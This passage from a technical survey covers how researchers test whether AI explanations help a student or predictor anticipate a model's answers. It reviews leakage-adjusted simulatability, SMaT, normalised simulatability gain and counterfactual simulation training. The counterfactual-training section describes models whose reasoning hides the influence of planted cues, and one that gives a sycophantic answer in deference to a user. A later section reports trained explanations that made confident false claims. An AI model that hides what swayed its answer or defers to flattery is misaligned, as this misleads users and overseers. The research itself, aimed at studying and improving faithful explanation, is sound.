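In an invented example, 80 of 100 explanations leak, and the observer predicts 60% of the answers in each group from the question alone. With explanations, it predicts 95% in the leaking group and 50% in the other. The gains are +35 and −10 points, and the LAS is their average, 12.5. Hase and colleagues weight the groups equally because an ordinary average over all 100 questions, here +26, would mostly reflect the leaking group. They estimate that human-written explanations leak about 85% of the time in one of their datasets and 97% in the other.

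Adjusting for leakage can change which explanations score best. On CommonsenseQA, one model's explanations let the observer predict 92.3% of its answers, the highest figure in the comparison, but their LAS was −1.3. With human explanations, the observer predicted 90.1% of answers, and the LAS was 14.7. As a check, three of the researchers took the observer's place for 600 examples. Their judgments about which explanations leaked correlated with the T5 model's at 0.53, but their scores for individual examples correlated at only 0.29.

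Pruthi and colleagues object that averaging the two groups does not clearly solve the problem. The leaking group still makes up half the score, and a code that gives away every answer produces a large gain there. If every explanation leaks, $n_0$ is zero and the LAS is undefined. They point out that if all but one leak, the score can be high. If the observer is right 60% of the time unaided and 100% with the code, $\text{LAS}_1$ is about 40 points. The one remaining example makes $\text{LAS}_0$ −100, 0 or +100, so the LAS is roughly −30, 20 or 70, depending on a single answer. Even 20 is higher than the 12.5 in the earlier example.

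Later experiments support the objection. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested LAS on StrategyQA and found that it was undefined for explanations that merely stated the answer. Explanations that restated the question and its answer as a sentence scored 0.131 on a scale from −1 to 1, while supporting facts written by people scored 0.024. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) also found that LAS gave quite high scores to restatements, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator", although human explanations still ranked first on its dataset. Both papers propose measures that compete with LAS, but the undefined score follows directly from the LAS formula.

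Withholding explanations during testing also has a drawback, because the test then measures only what carries over to other inputs. "The passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine" may let a reader predict exactly how a model will answer the next question about that passage, but it teaches a student little about other passages. If people will have the explanation when they need it, a test that hides it may undervalue it. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, therefore let a trained model see whatever a person in a planned study would see, and use its accuracy to decide which explanations are worth testing on people. When one explanation helped their trained model much more than another, it also helped people more.

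### Other students, including people

A ranking of explanation methods would be of little use if it changed completely with each student. Pruthi and colleagues compared the rankings from seven combinations of student and learning method, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The correlations for the 21 pairs of rankings ranged from 0.28 to 0.89 and averaged 0.52, so on average two rankings put about three quarters of the pairs of methods in the same order. The rankings varied much less when only settings such as the student's learning rate and size changed, with an average correlation of 0.95.

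They also used thirty crowdworkers as students. Each worker read 60 film reviews and tried to learn how the teacher judged them. The first 40 reviews had highlights from LIME, from attention or from random selection, depending on the worker's group, and the last 20 had none. The teacher was right 93.5% of the time, so a worker could have predicted it well just by judging the reviews well. To prevent this, the researchers chose the reviews so that the teacher was wrong about half of them.

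The workers predicted 68% of the teacher's verdicts after seeing highlights from LIME, 69% after seeing highlights from attention and 75% after seeing random ones. None of the differences was statistically significant, and there was no group without highlights. With about ten people per group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but it found no evidence that the attention highlights that helped the models also help people. Forty examples may be too few for a person to learn to predict a classifier, whereas the models had at least 1,000.

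*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave people a better chance of learning to predict a model. Participants tried to predict whether a classifier would call a hotel review genuine or fake. People are only about 60% accurate when they judge for themselves whether such reviews are genuine. Participants could also edit each review and watch the classifier's confidence change. As before, they saw explanations only in training.

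No explanation clearly improved participants' predictions. With a classifier that adds up a weight for each word, participants who had seen the weights predicted 54.5% of its verdicts, compared with 53.1% for those who had not. But those who had seen the weights were better at editing new reviews to lower the classifier's confidence, by 8.9 percentage points on average compared with 5.9. Simulation accuracy can miss this kind of partial knowledge, because someone can learn that "my family" makes the classifier more likely to label a review fake without being able to weigh all the words in a review and predict the verdict.

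### Training the explainer through the student

Pruthi and colleagues suggested using the student's results to improve the explanations. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso, Pruthi and colleagues, 2022) did this with a method called Scaffold-Maximizing Training (SMaT), named after scaffolding in education, the temporary support that a teacher gives a learner.

The teacher's answers stay fixed, and only the *explainer*, the part that chooses the highlights, changes. A transformer, the kind of network behind BERT and current language models, has many attention heads, and each head assigns its own attention weights to the words. SMaT's explainer assigns each head an importance score and combines the heads' attention into one set of highlights. The film-review model has 48 heads, so its explainer has only 48 numbers to learn.

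Training has two objectives, one inside the other:

$$\theta^*(\phi) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\Big[\ell\big(S_\theta(x), T(x)\big) + \beta\, d\big(E_\theta(x), E_\phi(x)\big)\Big]$$

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{held out}}\Big[\ell\big(S_{\theta^*(\phi)}(x), T(x)\big)\Big]$$

The inner objective, on the first line, trains the student's weights $\theta$ so that its answers match the teacher's and its highlights $E_\theta$ match the explainer's highlights $E_\phi$. The loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch in answers, $d$ measures the mismatch in highlights, and $\beta$ sets how much the highlights count. The outer objective, on the second line, adjusts the explainer's parameters $\phi$ so that a student trained on its highlights predicts the teacher well on other examples.

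In the outer objective, the student gets only the text, not the highlights, so the explainer cannot lower this loss by hiding answers in them.

Applying the formulas literally would require training a new student after every change to the explainer. The language-model methods in the previous section avoid this retraining by keeping the student's weights fixed. SMaT reduces it by updating the student and explainer in turn. After each student update, it calculates how a small change in $\phi$ would alter the student's next update and, in turn, its errors on held-out examples. It then moves $\phi$ in the direction that reduces those errors. This calculation is possible because highlights are numbers that can change smoothly, unlike the words of a written rationale.

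Fernandes and colleagues tested SMaT on film reviews, on photographs from the CIFAR-100 collection, and on predicting how experts would rate machine translations. The answers in the last task are scores, so its results are correlations between the student's scores and the teacher's. Each result is the median of five students.

| Task and number of training examples | No explanation | Best fixed explanation | SMaT |
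|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 500 | 81.7% | 84.8% | 91.5% |
| Film reviews, 1,000 | 83.4% | 85.7% | 92.6% |
| Film reviews, 2,000 | 84.8% | 91.5% | 92.8% |
| Photographs, 4,500 | 84.0% | 84.8% | 85.4% |
| Translation ratings, 4,200 | 0.772 | 0.854 | 0.863 |
| Translation ratings, 8,400 | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.856 |

The gain on film reviews was large, especially with little data. A student trained on 500 explained reviews did better than one trained on 2,000 unexplained ones. On the other two tasks, SMaT was only slightly better than the best fixed method, and with 8,400 translations it was slightly worse. But the best fixed method varied from row to row, so someone using a fixed method would first have to find out which was best.

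SMaT's highlights also looked more like those a person would choose. On film reviews that people had annotated, SMaT ranked a word they had highlighted above one they had not 73% of the time, compared with 68% for the best fixed method. For photographs, three volunteers ranked SMaT's highlights as closest to how they would explain the decision themselves. The training did not reward this resemblance. The resemblance is some reassurance that the explainer had not learned a signal useful only to machines, but it doesn't prove that the highlighted words caused the teacher's answers.

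### What a score belongs to

Integrated gradients had opposite effects in the two studies, both measured with 1,000 film reviews. Pruthi and colleagues ranked it second for the BERT-base student, and it raised that student's accuracy from 91.5% to 92.6%. In the SMaT experiments, it lowered the student's accuracy from 83.4% to 81.8%. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how they prepared the highlights. They gave the student a score for every word, while Pruthi and colleagues kept only the top tenth. The two studies also used different teacher and student models.

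Even the trivial code can appear useful with some students. It lowered BERT-base's score by almost 9 points with attention regularisation, but with 4,000 reviews and the second task, it raised the BiLSTM's score from 71.1% to 77.4%, close to the 78.1% from attention explanations. Predicting where the code's highlights fall requires working out the verdict, so the second task gives the student extra practice at the first. Random highlights also raised the score, to 75.8%, which suggests that this student benefited from almost any second task. With 8,000 reviews, the code's advantage shrank to 0.6 points. A good test should therefore compare explanations with random and deliberately empty ones, as well as with no explanation.

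A simulation score therefore depends on the explanation, the student and the learning method. Attention explanations add 2.4 points for a BERT-base student trained on 1,000 reviews with attention regularisation, but the gain may differ if any of these changes. Averaging over several students, as Pruthi and colleagues recommend, makes a ranking more stable, but the ranking still depends on which students are included.

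Comparing explanations of different forms, such as a sentence and a set of highlighted words, is harder still, because they may contain different amounts of information and a student needs a different way of learning from each. Pruthi and colleagues compared only explanations of the same form and left this problem open. Hong and Roth applied the test to language-model rationales in 2026, using both a trained student and a model that read the explanation in its prompt. The two sets of results agreed best for chains of thought. For highlighted evidence the agreement was weak or negative, so an explanation that helps a model when included in its prompt may still be poor training material.

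## Reading an explanation to predict the model that wrote it

Pruthi and colleagues hide the explanation during the test, while other researchers leave it visible and change the question. They call the altered question a counterfactual question. An explanation of why a patient has heart disease reveals the model's answer about that patient, but a reader still has to work out what the model would conclude about a similar patient who is ten years older.

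### The two-condition test

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) have a language model answer a question and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, then predicts how the first will answer a counterfactual question. It is given the original question, the first model's answer and the counterfactual question, and makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it.

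The gain is the difference between the predictor's accuracy in these two conditions. Since a predictor that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement. They call the result *normalised simulatability gain* (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 75% to 83%, they close 8 of the remaining 25 points, and the NSG is 0.32. A fall from 75% to 70% gives −0.20. The measure becomes unstable when the starting accuracy is near 100%, since a rise from 95% to 97% gives 0.40.

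The test used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Six are tables of records about people, and the model has to judge, for example, whether a patient has diabetes or whether an employee will soon leave the company. In the seventh, Moral Machines, the model has to choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. For the six tables, each counterfactual question is another record from the same table that differs from the original in at most two features. This avoids the impossible cases that an earlier method created by changing one feature at a time, such as a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40.

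Knowing the right answers would not help a predictor much here, because the models being predicted were often wrong. Qwen 3 32B, for example, averaged 55% accuracy on the six datasets that have known answers.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, and each model's explanations helped predict its behavior. Averaged over five predictors, the explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, an NSG of 11% to 37%. The table shows seven of the models.

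| Explained model | Predictors' accuracy without explanation (%) | With explanation (%) | NSG (%) | All five predictors wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
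| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

The smallest models explained themselves worst, but among the proprietary models size made no clear difference.

The last column gives the share of cases that Mayne and colleagues call "highly misleading", meaning that every predictor was wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, four men die if the car goes straight and four women die if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the men and women changed places, it swerved, so the men died both times. A reader who believed the stated principle would have wrongly predicted that it would go straight again.

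Some of these cases may reflect hard questions rather than misleading explanations, because the count does not exclude questions the predictors would also have got wrong without the explanation. No explanation can make a model that answers inconsistently perfectly predictable. Mayne and colleagues sampled two models repeatedly and estimated that a perfect predictor would reach an NSG of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, so inconsistency explains less than half of the shortfall.

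### Explanations borrowed from other models

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. The predictor still had to predict the original model.

| Explained model's family | NSG with its own explanation (%) | NSG with another model's explanation (%) | Difference (points) |
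|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanation helped predictors more than another model's did, by more than chance would explain. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's listed low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models disagreed about a counterfactual employee who had been there longer and had more education. All five predictors were right only when they read the explanation from the model they were predicting.

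Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. Some of the advantage could come from private reasoning that a model writes before answering, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason this way, still had a small advantage. Another possible, simpler explanation is that a model that generally gives weight to length of service will tend both to mention it and to act on it, without using any information about how it reached this particular answer.

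Explanations from other models produced between 88% and 95% of the normalised gain, so the advantage of a model's own explanations is small. The predictors therefore learned mostly how a competent model might justify that answer, and only a little that was specific to the model they were predicting.

### Chains of thought, justifications and quoted evidence

Hong and Roth compared several kinds of explanation in a June 2026 study, using questions about Wikipedia passages. They explained answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. They tested chains of thought, rationales written after the answer, and highlighted evidence. To produce the highlighted evidence, a program changed parts of the passage to find which sentence or word most affected the answer, then put that sentence or word into a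 fixed template. In another version, a language model rewrote the evidence as a fluent explanation. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions across 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
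| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Evidence rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

Chains of thought helped the predictor most. After reading Llama's, it corrected 332 wrong predictions and changed 43 correct ones to wrong. Quoted sentences came second, and a random sentence from the passage helped much less than the most influential one (4.5 points compared with 16.9 for Llama). The second-place ranking is less certain, because quoted sentences improved predictions about Llama by only 3.9 points when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini as the predictor, while chains of thought still improved them by 17.9.

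Hong and Roth say the predictor had the passage, but the prompts they print contain only the two questions, the model's answer and the explanation. If those prompts are complete, a quoted sentence helps partly by supplying some of the missing text. That would explain why a whole sentence helped and a single word did not, and why fluent rewriting removed most of the benefit. In one example, the quoted sentence includes both a method Arthur Woolf invented in 1804 and an engine he patented in 1805. The rewritten version keeps the patent, which was the subject of the first question, but drops the earlier invention, which a follow-up question might ask about.

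The size of the advantage Hong and Roth found for chains of thought may not carry over to other tests. Mayne and colleagues found the reverse with Qwen 3 models, whose explanations to the user were more helpful than their chains of thought. The chains of thought in the two studies also differed greatly in length. Those in Hong and Roth's study averaged 31 to 36 words, while the Qwen 3 models' averaged 722, more than five times the length of the explanations they were compared with. A predictor may find the useful part of a short chain of thought more easily.

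### Using one model's reasoning to predict another

Hong and Roth also gave the predictor one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict a different model. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when the predictor was predicting Llama, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting the other two models. Some of these models may be easier to predict than others, so it is fairer to compare different sources of reasoning for the same predicted model.

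| Predicted model | With Llama's reasoning | With Mistral's reasoning | With Qwen's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0 | 19.0 | 22.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.3 | 18.4 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.1 | 21.8 | 22.3 |

Each model's own reasoning helped most, but sometimes by less than a point. On average, the other models' reasoning gave about nine tenths of the gain. That is close to the share in Mayne and colleagues' experiment, although the tasks differed and Hong and Roth did not require the two models to give the same answer. They draw the same conclusion, that most of the gain comes from information about the task and a smaller part from information about the model.

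### What a trained student learned from the same explanations

To check the predictor's results, Hong and Roth followed Pruthi and colleagues' approach and trained Qwen2.5 students with 3 billion weights to imitate each explained model. Two versions trained on the same questions, and both had to write an answer and some reasoning. The loss covered only the explained model's answers for one version, and both its answers and its explanations for the other. Both versions then answered the counterfactual questions with the passage but without the explained model's explanations.

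Training on Llama's chains of thought raised the student's agreement with Llama by 15.3 points. With Mistral, chains of thought raised agreement by only 3.3 points, slightly less than the 4.3 points from rationales written after the answer. Quoted sentences, which had raised the predictor's accuracy by 10 to 17 points, changed the students' agreement by between −1.0 and 0.2 points.

Hong and Roth attribute the disagreement to the difference between using an explanation immediately and learning from it. The missing passage suggests another reason. The students had the passage during the test, so a sentence quoted from it gave them only what they could already read. The study's measure of agreement, a rank correlation for each kind of explanation, is weak evidence for either account because it rests on three models and two closely related ways of scoring the same answers.

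### People as predictors

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), the same researchers, Hong and Roth, asked 28 volunteers to predict how a "robot", in fact GPT-4, would answer yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a variant, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Language models generated three sets of variants. In each of the other four sets, the variants differed from the original questions by a particular kind of change, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact.

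With explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700 that could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. People who become more confident without becoming much more accurate may rely on a model when they should not.

The volunteers' notes on individual cases show that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the variant. They helped little when the variant was almost the same as the first question, because people had already guessed that the answer would stay the same. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people away from a correct prediction. For example, one volunteer reasoned that, since the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

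Language models gained far more from the same kind of material. On average, a weaker predictor improved by about 30 points and a stronger one by about 15. These models could apparently decline to guess, so some of their improvement may come from answering more often. Unlike in the June study, chains of thought were no better than rationales written after the answer. On the questions the volunteers answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so its results are a poor substitute for a test with people.

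### Training a model to make itself predictable

Researchers can also reward a model during training for writing explanations that help a predictor. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train a model to write reasoning from which a predictor can tell how the model would answer a different question. They call this method Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST).

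The main experiments add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". The counterfactual question is the same question without the cue. Such cues changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on 35% of questions from a general knowledge test, but its reasoning often included no mention of their influence.

The predictor guesses how the model would answer the question without the cue, once from the model's cued answer alone and once from that answer and the model's reasoning. The reward depends on both guesses.

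| Guess from answer and reasoning | Guess from answer alone | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −1 |
| Wrong | Right | −5 |

Suppose the professor's opinion changes the model's answer from A to B. A predictor that sees only the answer B will probably predict, wrongly, that the model would also answer B without the opinion. If the reasoning shows that the evidence favored A and that the model deferred to the professor, the predictor can correctly predict A, and the reward is 5. If the reasoning gives made-up grounds for B, the predictor is wrong with or without it, and the reward is −1. The reward is lowest when the reasoning attributes the answer to the opinion but the model would have answered B anyway, because the reasoning misleads a predictor that would have been right without it.

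A model that hides the influence of a cue may never write an honest version by chance. CST therefore asks an untrained copy of the model to rewrite the failed reasoning so that it admits the cue's influence, and keeps a rewritten version only if the predictor then guesses correctly. Training raises the probability of good reasoning and lowers the probability of bad reasoning:

$$\mathcal{L} = -R^{+}\log p(r^{+}, y^{+} \mid x) \;-\; \lambda\,|R^{-}|\,\log\big(1 - p(r^{-}, y^{-} \mid x)\big)$$

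For question $x$, $r^{+}$ and $y^{+}$ are reasoning and an answer that earned the positive reward $R^{+}$, and $r^{-}$ and $y^{-}$ are reasoning and an answer that earned the negative reward $R^{-}$. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.4. The model then answers the training questions again, and the process repeats for up to six rounds.

CST worked well with cues. Hase and Potts score the predictor by combining how often it notices that a cue changed the answer with how often it avoids a false alarm. For gpt-oss-120b, CST raised this score by 35 points on the general knowledge questions. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the predictor caught 12% of the changed answers before training and 87% afterward, with false alarms below 3%. Simply telling another model, Qwen3-235B, how the test worked raised its score by 11 points, while CST raised it by 36.

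CST does not try to make the model ignore the cue. In one test question, a woman has eaten a doughnut that her husband was saving, and the user remarks that this doesn't seem morally unacceptable. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion and agreed with it, but did not say that the opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it reasoned that most people would disapprove, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." It still gave the same flattering answer, but readers could now see that the user's opinion had influenced it.

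The reward could even encourage deference to cues. A model can earn a reward of 5 only when the answer alone misleads the predictor, which happens mostly when a cue has changed the answer. Hase and Potts found that a reward of 5 kept the influence of cues roughly constant in the larger models, and that higher rewards could increase it.

### What the model has to guess

CST helped much less on general counterfactual questions. A language model wrote these by, for example, asking about a different object or replacing "most" with "least". Hase and Potts kept only the questions on which the predictor and the explained model disagreed about the right answer, so that the predictor could not succeed by giving its own answer. Training raised the predictor's accuracy by about 2 points for gpt-oss-120b on the sentence questions. On two of four datasets, the rise came from changes in the model's answers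 rather than better reasoning, since a predictor that saw only the answers also improved. Accuracy did not improve on the general knowledge test.

A further experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why. They moved the cue from the original question to the counterfactual one, so the model had to explain in advance how a cue would affect it. The trained model could only guess which cue to discuss. If it wrote about a hidden answer key and the counterfactual question mentioned a professor, its explanation did not help the predictor. General counterfactual questions make guessing even harder, because almost anything in the original question might change.

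The model also learned a narrower skill than mentioning whatever influenced its answer. Training on cues that argued against an answer raised the score only from 53% to 57%, even though the researchers trained and tested on the same kinds of cue. The same model went from 34% to 72% with cues in favor of an answer. Training on cues did not help with general counterfactual questions.

### Trained explanations that misled strong predictors

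Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, turned to real conversations as a broader source of training data. Their system, CHIVE, finds something odd in a model's response and has another model investigate by editing the prompt. In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B said that a function called with the values 10 and 2 returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The familiar names had apparently misled the model about what the code does.

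Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such investigations to train models in two ways. In the first, the model received its own response and a proposed edit, and learned to predict whether the edit would change its behavior. This worked for both models they trained, one with 8 billion weights and one with 397 billion. It also carried over to conversations from another source and to questions with cues like Hase and Potts's, which were not used in training. On the new conversations, both models were about as accurate as the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 given the same conversations.

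In the second, the models learned to write explanations like the investigator's. The larger model improved from 59% to 68% at recognizing when a cue had caused its answer, but the smaller one did not improve. The researchers then gave the explanations to other models, which had to predict the effects of edits in new conversations. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. The explanations contained confident, specific claims about which edits would change the behavior, and many of them were wrong.

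A likely reason is that the investigator wrote its explanations after running the experiments, while the trained model has to write its own without running any. The trained model can learn to sound as if it had tested the effect of renaming an input without knowing what the test would show. The tutoring examples in DICE had the same weakness, because their writers had seen the solution and the tutor had not. Even an unreliable explanation can improve a weak predictor's guesses, since they are poor without it, but a strong predictor often gives up a good guess by trusting the explanation.

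Neither form of training produced clear evidence that the models were using information only they could access. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about one of them, that model predicted its own behavior no better than the other model did. This doesn't contradict the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, because their models had no such training and were explaining answers to much simpler questions. But it shows that an outside model with enough examples can predict a model's behavior as well as that model can.

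Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help Claude Opus 4.8 predict the effects of prompt edits any better than it could from the conversation alone. The tool whose output Karvonen and colleagues studied most closely usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but it identified the first as a cause of the second for fewer than 1% of the edits that had an effect.

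### Why the results differ

The strength of the predictor accounts for some of the difference between these findings. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 65.0% to 76.9%, and that of the stronger Gemini 3 Flash from 79.4% to 84.2%. Gemini had less room to improve, but explanations also closed a smaller share of its gap to perfect accuracy, with an NSG of about 23% compared with 34% for Qwen. So an average over mostly weak predictors may overstate how much explanations help a strong one.

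Some of the gain also comes from correcting a predictor's habits. Mayne and colleagues' predictors expected too much change. When the explained model had given the same answer to both questions, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a different one 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% with it. In Hong and Roth's January study, the predictors tended to repeat the model's first answer. When GPT-4's first answer had been wrong and language models had written the variants, its explanations made the predictors 20 to 30 points less likely to repeat that answer. Both shifts counted as gains, though they went in opposite directions, and a predictor without either habit would have had less to gain from the explanations.

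Explanations also help more when their writer can anticipate what will change. Mayne and colleagues' records have between 8 and 13 features, only one or two of which change, so a short paragraph can cover the ones that matter. The NSG fell when more features changed. It was also much lower on Moral Machines (6%) than on the diabetes records (43%), and on the moral questions the explanations of all four Gemma 3 models made predictions worse. CST produced its largest gains with planted cues, where there is one obvious thing to mention. In Karvonen and colleagues' conversations, the cause could be any phrase in a long prompt.

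CST keeps a piece of reasoning as a good example only after a predictor has used it to make a correct prediction. Karvonen and colleagues trained their models to imitate explanations written by another model, without checking whether the models' own explanations were true. Rewarding those explanations for improving a strong predictor's accuracy might remove the confident errors, although CST's small gains on general questions suggest that this would not be easy.

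## How the two scores can disagree about the same explanation

Student accuracy and simulation accuracy differ only on questions the teacher gets wrong, because otherwise the teacher's answer is the gold answer.

This limits how far apart they can be. As before, $y_i$, $t_i$ and $s_i$ are the gold answer, the teacher's answer and the student's answer to question $i$. There are $N$ questions, and the teacher gets $E$ of them wrong. When we subtract one score from the other, every question the teacher gets right cancels out:

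$$\text{student accuracy} - \text{simulation accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,t_i \neq y_i}\big(\mathbb{1}[s_i = y_i] - \mathbb{1}[s_i = t_i]\big)$$

The sum has $E$ terms. A term is 1 if the student gives the gold answer, −1 if it repeats the teacher's mistake, and 0 if it makes a different mistake. The sum therefore lies between $-E$ and $E$, so

$$\big|\,\text{student accuracy} - \text{simulation accuracy}\,\big| \;\le\; \frac{E}{N}$$

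The right-hand side is the teacher's error rate. The bound holds only when both scores come from the same student on the same test set.

### A hundred leap years

In an invented example, a teacher answers 100 questions such as "Is 1900 a leap year?" It treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. But a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so the teacher wrongly answers "yes" for 1900 and 2100. It gets 80 of the 100 questions right.

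Explanation A teaches the full calendar rule. Explanation B describes the rule that the teacher actually uses.

| Explanation | Student right, of the 80 the teacher gets right | Student right, of the 20 the teacher gets wrong | Student accuracy (%) | Simulation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| A, the correct rule | 75 | 15 | 90 | 80 |
| B, the teacher's rule | 76 | 2 | 78 | 94 |

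Explanation A leads to higher student accuracy, while explanation B leads to higher simulation accuracy. Both explanations score better than no explanation on both measures, so researchers who reported only one score would see no problem with the explanation that scored higher.

With yes-or-no questions, the two scores rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders whenever the gap in the number of questions their students get right is larger on the teacher's mistakes than on its correct answers. Here B's student gets one more question right among the 80 the teacher answered correctly and 13 fewer among the 20 it missed. B is therefore 12 points behind on student accuracy. It is 14 points ahead on simulation accuracy, because the extra correct answer and the 13 extra mistakes all match the teacher's answers.

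A teacher that follows the faulty rule could still write explanation A if someone gave it the correct answers and asked for the steps. Cetin and colleagues train their teachers roughly this way, with the solution in the prompt. Such an explanation can teach well without showing how the teacher would reach an answer on its own, so readers may be surprised by the teacher's answer about 1900.

### Matching a teacher and overtaking it

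A student with a simulation accuracy of 100% has the same accuracy as its teacher. A student that answers n more questions correctly than its teacher must disagree with the teacher on at least n questions.

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton et al., 2021) draws the same distinction for image classifiers, between matching the teacher's predictions and doing well on new data. When a model taught another of the same design, the student failed to match the teacher but did better on new images. When the teacher was much more accurate than the student, such as a combination of several networks, closer matching improved the student. The bound helps explain both results. If the teacher is much more accurate, most disagreements are the student's errors, so removing them helps, but if the two are about equally accurate, many of the disagreements are the teacher's errors.

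*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) studied distillation in language models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Distillation raised the smaller students' average scores by up to 10%, but on mathematics tasks the study found no statistically significant correlation between a student's accuracy and its agreement with its teacher. If the teachers had been nearly perfect, accuracy and agreement would have had to rise and fall together, so the result probably depends on the teachers making many mistakes. Accurate students also did not always follow their teachers' reasoning, but the study measured this by overlap in wording, and two sound solutions can share few words.

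### Both scores in one experiment

*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) reports both scores for the same explanations. A classifier labels a text, an explainer picks out a few words, and a simple student model guesses the label from those words. In the table, the explainer picks the words the classifier gave the most attention.

| Task | Classifier's error rate (%) | Student accuracy (%) | Simulation accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
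|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 3.7 | 95.6 | 97.6 | 2.0 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 8.2 | 89.5 | 93.1 | 3.6 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 13.8 | 82.4 | 84.2 | 1.8 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 21.7 | 71.0 | 78.7 | 7.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 24.2 | 70.2 | 81.0 | 10.8 |

The difference is always smaller than the classifier's error rate, as it must be. It is largest on the two tasks where the classifier makes the most mistakes, but it is smaller on SST than on IMDB, which is possible because the error rate sets only an upper limit. In every row, the student repeated more of the classifier's mistakes than it corrected.

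The two scores mostly ranked the explainers in the same order. One small reversal involved two explanations of the same film-review classifier. Highlighting a fixed number of words gave higher simulation accuracy (93.3% against 92.6%), but highlighting a variable number gave higher student accuracy (90.0% against 89.6%).

The two scores disagreed more when people took the student's place. Two annotators read explanations of 200 SNLI examples, seeing one sentence in full and a few words from the other. One explainer chose words by repeatedly deleting whichever word had the most attention. With its explanations, the annotators gave the gold answer 83.5% of the time and the classifier's answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 70.0% and 73.5% for the simple student model. The annotators presumably used their own understanding of the sentences, which made them better at the task than at imitating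 the classifier.

### Why a test of prediction needs a fallible teacher

If a teacher is right 99% of the time, the two scores can differ by at most one percentage point. High simulation accuracy then shows little beyond the student's skill at the task. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that people's preconceptions interfere most with simulation when a model's outputs differ from the true labels on only a few examples. Someone who answers by their own judgment would then rarely see evidence that the model answers differently.

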